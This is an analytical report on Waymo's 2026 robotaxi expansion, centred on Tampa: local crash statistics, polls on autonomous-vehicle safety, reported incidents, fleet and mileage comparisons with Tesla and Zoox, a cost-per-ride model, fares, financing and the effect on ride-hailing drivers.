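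Groups representing disabled and older people made the most specific case for the service. Scott Young, board chair of Lighthouse for the Blind & Low Vision, told Waymo that transportation is the "number one barrier" to independence for the group's clients, many of whom had to stop driving when they lost their sight. Laura Streed of AARP Florida said Waymo would help people who no longer want to drive. Waymo published these statements to promote its service and was unlikely to choose critical ones, but the need they describe is real.

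Ordinary residents were more divided. "I just don't trust the robots," one person told Tampa Bay 28, a local television station. Jody Sacone, who lives in Austin and sees Waymos pass her home every day, told the station that the cars occasionally get stuck when something odd happens on a busy street but otherwise cause no problems.

*Waymo expansion* (DeVine, 2026), a FOX 13 report published the day after the July announcement, had a headline about the rollout sparking a "safety debate". Much of that debate is missing from the public record. By early December, no statements about Waymo had been found from Tampa's taxi or ride-hailing drivers, school officials, or police and fire chiefs. They may well object, as taxi companies did in Las Vegas, but there is no good evidence of what their objections are.

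### Whether a dangerous city gains the most

Traffic crashes in Tampa kill an average of 44 people a year and leave another 289 with life-altering injuries, according to the city's *Why Vision Zero?* page. Hillsborough County, which includes Tampa, had 273 traffic deaths in 2021, 87 of them pedestrians (WUSF, *Tampa Bay traffic deaths soared in 2021*, 2022). Lisa Silva, a county transportation planner, more recently said the annual toll was "still over 200" (Tampa Bay 28, *Leaders searching for answers during Safe Streets Week as pedestrian deaths soar*). The region ranked fourth among the most dangerous US metropolitan areas for pedestrians in 2022, according to Carnow's *Tampa Mapped its Most Dangerous Roads to Reduce Deadly Incidents*.

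Nationally, pedestrian deaths fell 7% in 2025 to a projected 6,732, the third straight annual decrease, according to *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), a report from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. By early December, no county total for 2025 or 2026 and no current count of cyclist deaths had been found, so it is unclear whether Tampa has also improved.

Castor's argument about reducing crashes is strongest in a city like Tampa. If Waymo crashes about as rarely there as it does elsewhere, each mile it takes over from a human driver prevents more injuries than it would in a city with safer drivers. Waymo also has a good national record with pedestrians.

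How much Tampa gains depends mostly on the size of the fleet. A rough estimate is

people spared each year = 333 × Waymo's share of driving × 0.95

where 333 is the city's yearly total of deaths and life-altering injuries, and 0.95 is Waymo's national reduction in serious crashes. Say that people drive 4 billion miles a year in Tampa, a round guess of 10,000 miles for each of about 400,000 residents, and that each Waymo drives 150 miles a day.

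| Waymo cars in Tampa | Share of the city's driving | Deaths and life-altering injuries avoided per year |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.05% | 0.2 |
| 730 | 1% | 3 |
| 7,300 | 10% | 32 |

A few dozen cars would spare about one person every six years. That estimate is probably too high, because the city's total may include crashes on freeways, where Waymo doesn't carry riders in Tampa. Also, a Waymo driving empty to its next pickup adds traffic rather than replacing a human driver. These empty miles also make Castor's prediction about congestion doubtful.

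The argument is right in principle, but Waymo would need hundreds of cars to make a visible difference to Tampa's totals. Street changes protect people from every driver. The region has done too little of this, according to a June column in Tampa Bay Beacons, *618 dead walkers. What’s Tampa Bay’s excuse?* (2026). The column cites Jersey City, which tested two makeshift roundabouts for a week and had no pedestrian deaths on its city-controlled streets in 2023. Tampa can welcome Waymo and rebuild its crossings, but the crossings would probably save more lives in the next few years.

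### Storms, schools and stadium traffic

Waymo opened to the public in Tampa on 1 September, midway through the June-to-November hurricane season. By early December, no Waymo hurricane plan for the city was public. Transport Topics reported that the company says it follows National Weather Service alerts and has refined its operations in extreme weather since floodwater swept away one of its cars in San Antonio.

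Alerts should work fairly well for hurricanes, which forecasters usually track for days. They are less useful for a summer thunderstorm that floods a street in half an hour. The Waymo that got stuck in Atlanta in May reached the water before the weather service had issued any flood alert. In Tampa, Waymo may therefore have more trouble with ordinary storms than with hurricanes.

Donald Slavik, a lawyer who has sued Tesla over its Autopilot system, asked in Gomez's article what a driverless car would do if a hurricane were coming. He was criticizing Tesla's reliance on cameras, so his remarks are not evidence about Waymo's sensors. But the question also applies to Waymo, which would most likely suspend service. That would keep its cars out of floodwater, but it could also strand the people Young and Streed described, who cannot or do not want to drive and may need a ride out before the storm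 arrives. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Transport Topics that pausing was the right short-term response, but that in the long term "you can't have a robotaxi service that can't function in inclement weather".

Waymo has made no known statement specifically about Tampa's school zones. The issue matters there because NHTSA's open school-bus inquiry probably covers Waymo's Jaguars in Tampa. The Hillsborough County School District is a partner in the City of Tampa's *Vision Zero Action Plan*, along with AARP and the campaign group Walk Bike Tampa, so the city has an obvious place to discuss the issue.

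Event traffic is hard to avoid in Waymo's Tampa service area. According to FOX 13's *Waymo driverless robotaxi service launches in Tampa*, the initial area covered nearly 50 square miles, from Westshore to Ybor City, and included the football stadium, the hockey arena and a baseball park. When a game ends, thousands of people walk into the road at about the same time, and police may close lanes or direct traffic by hand.

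### What has gone wrong in Tampa

The only publicly known incident involving a Waymo in Tampa as of early December happened in stadium traffic. Brisk (2026), in *University of Tampa students recall a Waymo ride gone wrong*, reported for the public radio station WUSF on 13 October that a driverless Waymo had driven into oncoming traffic after a Tampa Bay Buccaneers game, leaving its passengers confused and frustrated. An image from the ride shows a man in the car looking at his phone as the car heads the wrong way.

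There are no known injuries from that ride, and the cause is unknown. The car may have misread temporary lanes or an officer's signals, or made a mistake unrelated to the game. Driving toward oncoming traffic is so dangerous that an explanation from Waymo would have been valuable even if nobody was hurt.

There have probably been other incidents. Waymo has to report many minor collisions to NHTSA, and local newspapers would have little reason to cover most of them. One known incident is not enough to show whether Waymo drives well or badly in Tampa.

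Most of the incidents in the local debate happened in other cities.

| Incident elsewhere | Where it came up in Tampa | Why it matters locally |
|---|---|---|
| Waymos passed stopped school buses in Austin | FOX 13, December 2025 and September 2026 | Tampa has the same generation of car |
| Waymos drove onto flooded roads in Atlanta | FOX 13, September 2026 | Tampa's streets flood in heavy rain |
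| A Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin | Gomez, August 2026 | Tampa's emergency crews have little experience with driverless cars |
| Waymos ran out of charge in holiday traffic in San Francisco | Gomez, August 2026 | Tampa has frequent stadium traffic |
| A Waymo had trouble with fireworks in San Francisco | FOX 13, September 2026 | Tampa also holds large public events |
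| A Waymo killed a shop cat named KitKat in San Francisco | Gomez, August 2026 | Small animals can get under a stopped car anywhere |

In the ambulance case, Waymo and emergency officials confirmed that a bystander's video showed the car blocking the street, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). NewsRadio WFLA covered the dead batteries locally in *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026). These cases are fair to raise in Tampa as warnings because Waymo's cars share their software, but they are not evidence that similar failures have happened there.

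### What polls found

The best local figures come from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. Its pollster surveyed 1,200 registered voters from 13 to 16 February 2026. The pollster told them that companies were testing and deploying autonomous vehicles in parts of the country, then asked, "Overall, do you believe autonomous vehicles are safe?" The institute's *Crosstabs (Party and Region)* (2026) gives the regional results.

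| Group | Sample | Safe | Unsafe | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Florida | 1,200 | 32% | 60% | 7% |
| Tampa Bay | 230 | 29% | 65% | 7% |
| Central Florida | 316 | 38% | 55% | 8% |
| Southeast Florida | 287 | 38% | 57% | 5% |

The Tampa Bay figure comes from only 230 people and has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the region may be no more skeptical than Florida as a whole. The pollster did, however, find a statistically significant difference between Tampa Bay and Central Florida. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same response, with 59% and 60% answering "unsafe".

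Voters under 45 were more likely than those 65 and older to consider the cars safe, according to Florida Daily. This complicates AARP's argument, since older people might gain the most from Waymo but trust it less. Still, an older person who distrusts driverless cars may prefer riding in one to staying at home.

National opinion looks similar. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), which surveyed 1,112 US adult citizens in early May, 32% were very or somewhat enthusiastic about the development of driverless cars and 61% were not very or not at all enthusiastic. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that only 5% of US adults had done so by February, so few people in either poll can have been judging from experience.

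The Florida question did not name Waymo or compare the cars with human drivers, so someone could reasonably answer "unsafe" and still think the average Tampa driver is worse.

No poll has shown whether opinion in Tampa changed after Waymo opened to everyone on 14 October. The James Madison Institute surveyed Florida voters again in July, but its *Marginals* (2026) contains no question about autonomous vehicles. The riders FOX 13 interviewed in September were enthusiastic. One, the head of a local professional women's association, said her nervousness eased as she talked to a friend during the ride. But people who accept an early invitation are probably keener on the technology than their neighbors. Waymo said it had welcomed "hundreds of thousands of riders" in Tampa, San Diego and San Antonio combined but gave no separate figure for Tampa.

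### Whether residents are test subjects

Critics of robotaxis often say that companies experiment on the public without its consent. No prominent person in Tampa is known to have made this complaint, but the poll results make it worth taking seriously there. Nearly two-thirds of the region's voters considered autonomous vehicles unsafe a few months before Waymo removed the specialists from its cars. Unlike Waymo's passengers, a cyclist in Hyde Park doesn't choose to take part.

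People don't consent individually to most road risks. Nobody asks pedestrians before a 16-year-old starts driving, for example. Florida's elected legislature allowed driverless cars, which is a form of collective consent. The comparison with a teenage driver is imperfect, though, because the state requires a 16-year-old to pass a driving test but did not require one of Waymo.

The label "test subject" also fits Tampa less well than Denver, where Waymo introduced a new van and faced untested winter conditions. It is partly accurate for Tampa, though, because Waymo was still learning how its cars would handle the city's storms and stadium crowds.

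Edward Longe, who works for the institute that commissioned the poll, argued in *Florida to Silicon Valley* (2026) that the 60% figure reflects people's dislike of giving up control to a system they "can't override", and has almost nothing to do with crash statistics or sensors. He wanted companies to explain how their systems make decisions and people to have real ways to audit and correct them, but he opposed heavy regulation.

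Longe may be right about some voters, but the poll can't show that because its questions were about safety, not control. His explanation also fits passengers better than pedestrians, who never controlled the cars around them. Publishing every serious mistake in Tampa, including those without a crash, would help with worries about both safety and control. Publication would not amount to consent, but it would let residents see the risk they were accepting.

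### What Tampa can do without a veto

Florida law bars Tampa from refusing Waymo or setting conditions on it. Brandon Campbell, who directs the city's mobility department, acknowledged this to Gomez and said the city's approach would depend on how willing each company was to talk. Waymo had given the city timelines and planned service areas, and had trained police officers and firefighters. Campbell was not aware of any meetings between local leaders and Tesla, which had already started driverless rides in Tampa.

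The contrast between the two companies shows the weakness of relying on goodwill. Waymo has cooperated, but Tampa could do little if it stopped. Axios Tampa Bay reported in February that some city leaders in Boston and Seattle, by contrast, were proposing to ban autonomous vehicles.

Tampa's lack of a veto probably didn't affect whether Waymo came, since the mayor and the council chairman both wanted it, but it matters more for what happens next. Campbell said the city would monitor reported crashes as it normally does, but a Waymo that drives the wrong way without hitting anything may never appear in those records. Tampa could ask Waymo to report such events voluntarily, along with blocked fire engines and cars stuck in floodwater, but there is no sign that it has.

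Tampa International Airport has more leverage because Waymo needs its agreement to pick up passengers there. The two were still negotiating in August. When Waymo opened its Tampa service to everyone in October, its announcement included San Antonio's airport but not Tampa's.

As of early December, the city was not known to have changed its policy after 14 October. The wrong-way ride had made the news the day before the opening, and Waymo went ahead on schedule.

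## Waymo's lead over Tesla and Zoox, and what the rides cost

Tesla started driverless rides in Tampa before Waymo opened to the public there, so some people can already choose between the two companies. Nationally, Waymo is well ahead of Tesla on almost every measure. Amazon's Zoox publishes much less about its service but is probably the smallest of the three.

### The three companies in late 2026

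| Measure | Waymo | Tesla | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with public rides | 15 | At least Austin, Dallas and Tampa | At least Las Vegas |
| Cars | 4,488 in November | More than 1,300 on 2 December | No current count found |
| Paid rides a week | "Over half a million" on 17 November | No figure found | No figure found |
| Driverless miles a week | About 6 million in late November | 558,000 in its best week to late October | No figure found |
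| Total driverless miles | 271.3 million through June | More than 1 million by 3 September | No figure found |

Waymo's ride and weekly mileage figures are second-hand. They come from the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose AI-written report collects Waymo's statements and filings. The Tesla car count comes from Robotaxi Tracker, a community project that combines public data with riders' sightings, as Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

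Driverless mileage is the easiest of these measures to misread, because only Tesla's miles with no monitor aboard are comparable to Waymo's. Waymo counts miles with nobody behind the wheel, including those its empty cars drive between trips. Tesla began its service in June 2025 with nobody behind the wheel but with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Those supervised miles are closer to Waymo's testing with a specialist than to its public service.

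By that measure, Tesla is growing fast from a low base. Its total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari notes that the company did not say whether these included supervised driving.

Tesla's total of 10 million miles by 2 December probably includes some driven with monitors. If Tesla had matched its weekly record of 558,000 miles every week from 3 September to 18 October, it would have reached about 4.6 million. It would then have needed to average 840,000 miles a week without monitors to reach 10 million, about 50% more than its record. That is possible for a fleet growing this quickly, but Tesla has not published figures that would confirm it.

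Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, declared victory over Waymo in October, writing that the race "was never a real contest". Tesla had driven 438,000 miles in Austin in one week without monitors, slightly more than Waymo's 406,000. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, points out that Musk was comparing Tesla's latest week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, because Waymo publishes its mileage about three months late. Waymo would still have been ahead if it had increased its Austin mileage by just 10% since the spring. Nationally, Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week that spring, seven times Tesla's best week.

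Even so, Tesla has achieved a lot in Austin. A year earlier it had no driverless service there without monitors, and by October it was driving about as much there as Waymo.

### How many cars each company has

Reports in 2026 put Waymo's fleet at anywhere from 3,500 to almost 4,500 cars, partly because the fleet was growing. Judging by its recalls, it grew from 3,067 cars in November 2025 to 3,791 the following spring, and probably passed 3,500 around February.

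Rounding explains some of the rest. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) rounds up the 3,871 cars in the June recall, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) gives 4,000 for October.

The counts also differ because a recall covers every car with the affected software, including those in repair, in testing or waiting for a city to open, while a count of cars in service leaves many of these out. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, reproduced a city-by-city list from Bloomberg dated 1 September. The ten cities with numbers add up to at least 3,600 cars, and San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had "dozens" each, bringing the total to at least 3,800. So 3,500 is either an old figure or a low estimate of the cars in service. About 4,000 was a good round number for the summer and early autumn, and 4,500 was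 closer for the whole fleet by late November.

State registrations are a worse guide to the cars carrying passengers. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported in *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) that Tesla had 1,507 driverless vehicles registered in Texas on 17 November and Waymo had 1,321. Just over half of Tesla's were Cybercabs, its two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals, and the rest were Model Y SUVs. Waymo had 874 Jaguars and 447 Ojais.

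A company can register a car long before anyone rides in it. Hale (2026), in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs registered by late November. Waymo's Texas registrations are an unreliable count of its cars in service for the same reason. Herger's list implies roughly 500 Waymos in the four Texas cities on 1 September, well under half the number registered eleven weeks later. Some of the extra cars had probably entered service by then, but others may not have.

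### Las Vegas as the direct contest

Las Vegas is the best place to compare the companies because all three want to serve the same few miles of hotels and casinos, using very different vehicles.

Zoox carries passengers in a small vehicle it designed from scratch, with two facing rows of seats and no steering wheel or pedals. Federal safety standards were written for cars with manual controls, so Zoox needed an exemption from NHTSA. The exemption it received in 2025 covered demonstrations, and its first public rides in Las Vegas that September were free. It began charging in August 2026, a month before Waymo opened there. Exemptions for commercial use have normally been limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer, which is plenty for Las Vegas but would hold Zoox back if it tried to match Waymo nationally.

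The Ojai keeps its steering wheel and pedals, so Waymo does not need an exemption for missing controls, and a firefighter or roadside worker can drive the car if it gets stuck. Zoox cannot offer that backup in the same way, but it does not have to give up space to an unused driver's seat.

Tesla has permission for five times as many cars as Waymo, but even the roughly 2,500 that Tesla's engineer hoped for would be nearly twice Tesla's national fleet in early December. Kothari reports that the vast majority of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida and that only Austin and Dallas have Cybercabs in service, with Miami due to follow on 10 December.

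Uber is the fourth contender, through its subsidiary Aviari. Uber sold its own self-driving unit in 2020 and now relies on other companies' cars. In Austin and Atlanta, people order Waymos through Uber's app. In Las Vegas, Waymo uses its own app, so Uber is both Waymo's partner and its rival, depending on the city. Lyft has a similar role in Nashville.

No company had published its Las Vegas ride numbers or waiting times by early December. With a few dozen cars in 24 square miles, Waymo had not yet beaten its rivals there, and Zoox had the advantage of starting earlier.

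### The target of one million rides a week

Waymo aimed to provide one million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. Its weekly rides grew from 250,000 in April 2025 to more than 400,000 in early February 2026 and 500,000 in late March.

The official figure has not changed since then. Alphabet gave no weekly number with its second-quarter results on 22 July or its third-quarter results on 28 October, according to FutureSearch. On 17 November a Waymo spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million trips each week".

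The real number was probably higher, judging by California data that Waymo's announcements leave out. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. On Herger's list, the Bay Area and Los Angeles have about 55% of Waymo's cars. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo was providing about 650,000 rides a week across the country. Cars in newer cities were probably less busy, so 600,000 may be closer. FutureSearch estimated 550,000 to 700,000 from the growth in mileage and cars.

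Herger's estimate of about 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week, would have put Waymo close to its target, but it almost certainly treats a statewide figure as a Bay Area one. It assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, while the state's data show only about 1.5 million in all of California in September, the record month. Using the 1.4 million as a statewide figure gives about 590,000 rides a week nationally.

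The target looks less strange once the rides are divided among the cars:

rides per car per day = weekly rides ÷ 7 ÷ number of cars

| Weekly rides | Cars | Rides per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 4,488 | 16 |
| 650,000 | 4,488 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,488 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 18 |

With its November fleet, Waymo would need 32 rides a day from every car. The average California ride was 4.25 miles, and 47.9% of the cars' miles there had no rider aboard, so 32 rides would mean about 260 miles of driving a day. At an average of 15 miles an hour in city traffic, that would take over 17 hours. That would leave less than seven hours for charging, cleaning and quiet periods overnight, which a few cars might manage but a whole fleet could not.

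With 8,000 cars, Waymo could meet its ride target if each car averaged 18 rides a day, fewer than the 24 its California cars averaged in September. According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo wanted 8,000 cars by the end of the year. It had 4,488 on 19 November, so it would have had to add about 3,500 in six weeks, after adding about 600 in the previous five months. The shortage of cars is therefore the main reason Waymo was going to miss its ride target.

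The November freeway pause makes a late surge even less likely. Hubbard found that California rides fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13% below the April peak, after Waymo stopped using freeways in May. Other causes, such as summer holidays, may have contributed, but rides recovered once freeway access returned. By early December, Waymo had not announced any figure close to a million.

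### What one ride costs Waymo

Waymo does not publish its cost per ride. A simple model can still show which costs matter most. Some costs, such as buying the car, are about the same each day however many people ride. Others, such as electricity, grow with each mile:

cost per ride = (daily costs ÷ rides per day) + (cost per mile × miles per ride)

The example assumes 20 rides a day and uses California's third-quarter average of 8.16 miles driven per ride, 4.25 with a passenger and 3.91 empty. The prices are assumptions chosen to be plausible, and none comes from Waymo.

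| Item | Assumption | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sensors | $100,000, worn out after five years | $2.75 |
| Cleaning | $15 a day | $0.75 |
| Depot space and staff | $20 a day | $1.00 |
| Remote staff | One on duty for every 43 cars, at $30 an hour | $0.85 |
| Roadside staff | One on duty for every 100 cars, at $40 an hour | $0.50 |
| Insurance | $20 a day | $1.00 |
| Charging | 8 cents a mile | $0.65 |
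| Tires and repairs | 10 cents a mile | $0.82 |
| Total | | $8.32 |

The ratio of 43 cars per remote worker comes from Waymo's February disclosure. The table leaves out interest, payment fees, mapping, software engineers and the head office.

Idle time has no row of its own because the number of rides already reflects it. A parked car costs nearly as much as one on a trip because its daily costs continue.

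| Change | New cost per ride | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10 rides a day instead of 20 | $15.17 | +$6.85 |
| Vehicle costs twice as much | $11.07 | +$2.75 |
| Insurance costs twice as much | $9.32 | +$1.00 |
| Twice as many remote staff per car | $9.17 | +$0.85 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $8.97 | +$0.65 |
| 30 rides a day instead of 20 | $6.04 | −$2.28 |

The number of rides each car gives affects the cost per ride by far the most. A cheap car that gives ten rides a day can cost more per ride than an expensive one that gives twenty. In the four new cities, Waymo has to pay for depots and local staff but has only a few dozen cars to spread those costs over, so its real cost per ride in Denver is probably much higher than in San Francisco.

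The 3.91 empty miles add only about 70 cents in electricity, tires and repairs, but they also take up time. If Waymo halved the empty miles and used the time saved to carry more passengers, each car could provide about 26 rides a day without driving any farther, and the cost per ride would fall to about $6.30.

In California the trend was the opposite. Hubbard reports that 47.9% of Waymo's miles there had no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Waymo drove 18% more miles but provided 3% fewer rides. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare new areas.

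California's utilities commission approved the expansion into San Diego and Sacramento in mid-August, so preparation for new areas could explain some of the empty driving. San Diego's public launch came two weeks later, which suggests that Waymo had been waiting for the commission's approval.

The same California data are a rare measure of how often the cars need human help. Waymo recorded 161,824 stops in which its remote staff helped a car, or about 4 for every 100 rides and one for every 206 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter. The count is probably lower than the number of questions the software sends, since Waymo says the software resolves most of them before anyone answers. If the cars need help as often elsewhere, 6 million miles a week would mean about 175 stops an hour across the country. Seventy workers could handle that on an ordinary day, which is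 why remote help is a small part of the cost in the example.

A human monitor in the car, at $25 an hour around the clock, would add $600 a day, or $30 a ride at 20 rides a day. That is more than three times all the other costs in the example combined, so no robotaxi company can make money until it removes the monitor.

### What passengers pay

In January 2026, Obi, an app that compares ride prices, published one of the few direct comparisons of Waymo, Uber and Lyft fares. It found that rides in the San Francisco Bay Area around the end of 2025 cost an average of about $19.70 with Waymo, $17.50 with Uber and $15.50 with Lyft. Waymo was about 13% more expensive than Uber and 27% more than Lyft. But passengers do not tip for Waymo rides, and with a 15% tip the average Uber ride would have cost slightly more than the average Waymo ride.

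Those prices are nearly a year old and come from Waymo's busiest market. No comparable survey of Denver, San Diego, Las Vegas or Tampa had been found by early December. Waymo may charge less in a new city to attract riders, or more because it has few cars there.

Waymo has also begun offering frequent riders a subscription, at first by invitation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026) reports that subscribers get free cancellations, 10% back in credits and priority when the app assigns cars. The credits alone would cover the fee for someone who spends $300 a month, or about 15 rides at $20. Priority matching is worth more where cars are scarce, but it also makes other riders wait longer.

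Waymo was able to charge more than Uber, which suggests that many passengers prefer its cars, at least in San Francisco. Some of them may have been tourists paying for the novelty, and that part of the premium would fade as robotaxis became common.

### Who pays for the expansion

With a $20 fare and the example's cost of $8.32, Waymo would have about $11.70 left from each ride. That has to cover nearly all of its other spending, including research.

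Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss separately, but includes it in Other Bets, a group of smaller businesses. Other Bets took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and had an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). At 600,000 rides a week and $20 a ride, Waymo would account for about $156 million of that revenue.

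The group's revenue rose only 8% over a year in which Waymo's California rides rose 53%. Either the other businesses shrank or Waymo earned less per ride, and Alphabet's figures do not show which.

Suppose Waymo was responsible for half of the spending behind that loss, or roughly $1 billion a quarter beyond the running costs in the example. At $11.70 a ride, it would need about 85 million rides a quarter to break even, or 6.6 million a week. A million rides a week would cover only about $150 million of the $1 billion. The estimate is crude, but Waymo would have to be very wrong about its own costs for the one-million target to make it profitable, so the target is better understood as a step toward a much larger service.

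For now, Waymo is paying for its growth with money from investors and lenders. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, or about $28 million for each car it had in November. In October it borrowed $5 billion, its first debt financing, from a group led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The loan adds some pressure to earn money from the cars, because lenders expect interest and repayment on schedule, while shareholders can wait many years for a profit.

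Waymo plans to use part of the loan to reach 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, Dimauro reported. The extra 15,500 cars would cost about $1.55 billion at the example's $100,000 each, which Waymo can afford. Adding them in time would be harder, because Waymo would have to add about 270 cars a week from late November 2026, compared with about 27 a week between June and November.

Waymo's plant in Mesa, Arizona, which it runs with the manufacturer Magna, should be large enough. Waymo said in 2025 that the plant could fit out tens of thousands of vehicles a year at full capacity. But the plant needs a supply of vehicles, and Congress may soon stop Waymo from importing the Ojai's base van. FutureSearch expects the first Hyundais to join the fleet in December, which would give Waymo an alternative if the driving system is ready for that car.

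Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter after absorbing the loss from Other Bets, so it can afford to keep funding those losses. Its shareholders may be less patient, since the company lost $482 billion in market value the day after it published those results. According to Hong, analysts blamed the search business rather than Waymo, but a company under pressure over its spending may look more closely at a division that loses over five dollars for each dollar it takes in.

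### What happens to human drivers

The money saved by removing the driver would otherwise go largely to people who drive for a living. The best recent evidence on their earnings is from Los Angeles, where an analysis by Gridwise, whose app helps drivers track their income, found that ride-hailing drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*).

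The timing fits the drivers' complaint but does not prove that Waymo caused the decline. Earnings can also fall because more people sign up to drive, Uber and Lyft keep a larger share of each fare, or fewer visitors come to the city. Los Angeles had major fires and protests in 2025, and Hubbard notes that the protests reduced Waymo's own ridership that summer. A comparison with similar cities that had no robotaxis would be much stronger evidence. Total earnings also don't measure hourly pay, which could hold steady while drivers get fewer hours.

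If a human driver gives two rides an hour in an eight-hour shift, one million robotaxi rides a week would replace at most roughly 8,900 shifts a day. The estimate is an upper limit because some passengers would otherwise have walked, taken a bus, driven themselves or stayed at home. A city with three dozen Waymos, each giving 20 rides a day, would lose at most 45 shifts a day. Drivers in Denver or Tampa are unlikely to have noticed much effect yet, but the Las Vegas taxi companies were right that a fleet of thousands would be a serious threat.

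New jobs in cleaning, charging and roadside help will replace some of the lost work. In the example, roadside and remote work together require about one person on duty for every 30 cars, so there will be far fewer of these jobs than driving jobs lost. Some of the remote jobs are in the Philippines.

### Whether an early lead lasts

Waymo has several advantages that rivals cannot quickly match. It has a long driverless crash record to show regulators and insurers, working relationships with officials in 15 cities, and experience with failures that other companies have not yet encountered. In August, Waymo also criticized the approach of turning a driver-assistance system into a fully driverless one, calling it a "false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read the remark as aimed at Tesla, although Waymo did not name the company. A system that needs a human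 to correct it once in a thousand miles is still far from safe without one, even if it can feel nearly finished.

Tesla's progress in Austin has weakened that argument but not refuted it. The company has removed the monitors and driven at least a million miles, but its record is still much too short to tell whether its cars are as safe as Waymo's. Waymo's 2025 study, which found a clear reduction in serious crashes, covered 56.7 million miles.

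The case for Tesla starts with manufacturing, since it builds its own cars in very large numbers, leaves out lidar and needs no imported vans. IT之家 reports that Tesla plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 to make room for the Cybercab, and to spend €3 billion on its Berlin factory, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. Paxton (2026), in *Cybercab Scale-up*, argues that Tesla is betting its approach will let it enter cities faster than Waymo, and sees some evidence for this in how widely Tesla's driver-assistance system already works. But that system has a human ready to take over, so its wide coverage shows little about where Tesla could safely operate without one.

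In the cost model, a $30,000 Cybercab would save Tesla about $1.90 a ride at 20 rides a day, if everything else stays the same. That matters because passengers can compare prices on their phones in seconds. But Tesla would lose this advantage if its cars averaged fewer than about 14 rides a day while Waymo's averaged 20. The Cybercab also has only two seats, so it cannot take a family of four, which may make it harder to keep busy at an airport or on the Las Vegas Strip.

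Early leads in the robotaxi business have not always lasted. General Motors' Cruise was Waymo's closest rival in San Francisco until 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. GM gave up on the service the following year. A similar crash could hurt Waymo more than a cheaper competitor could. The same is true of Tesla, which has a less established safety record.

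Waymo will probably remain the largest American robotaxi company through 2027, because Tesla would have to increase its October mileage about tenfold to match Waymo's November mileage. After that, Waymo's lead depends mostly on whether Tesla can keep thousands of cars driving safely without monitors. If it can, Waymo will have to cut the cost of its vehicles quickly and will find it difficult to keep charging more than Uber. The Hyundai may help more with vehicle costs than any new city, since Waymo would no longer have to depend on the Chinese van or pay the tariffs on it.
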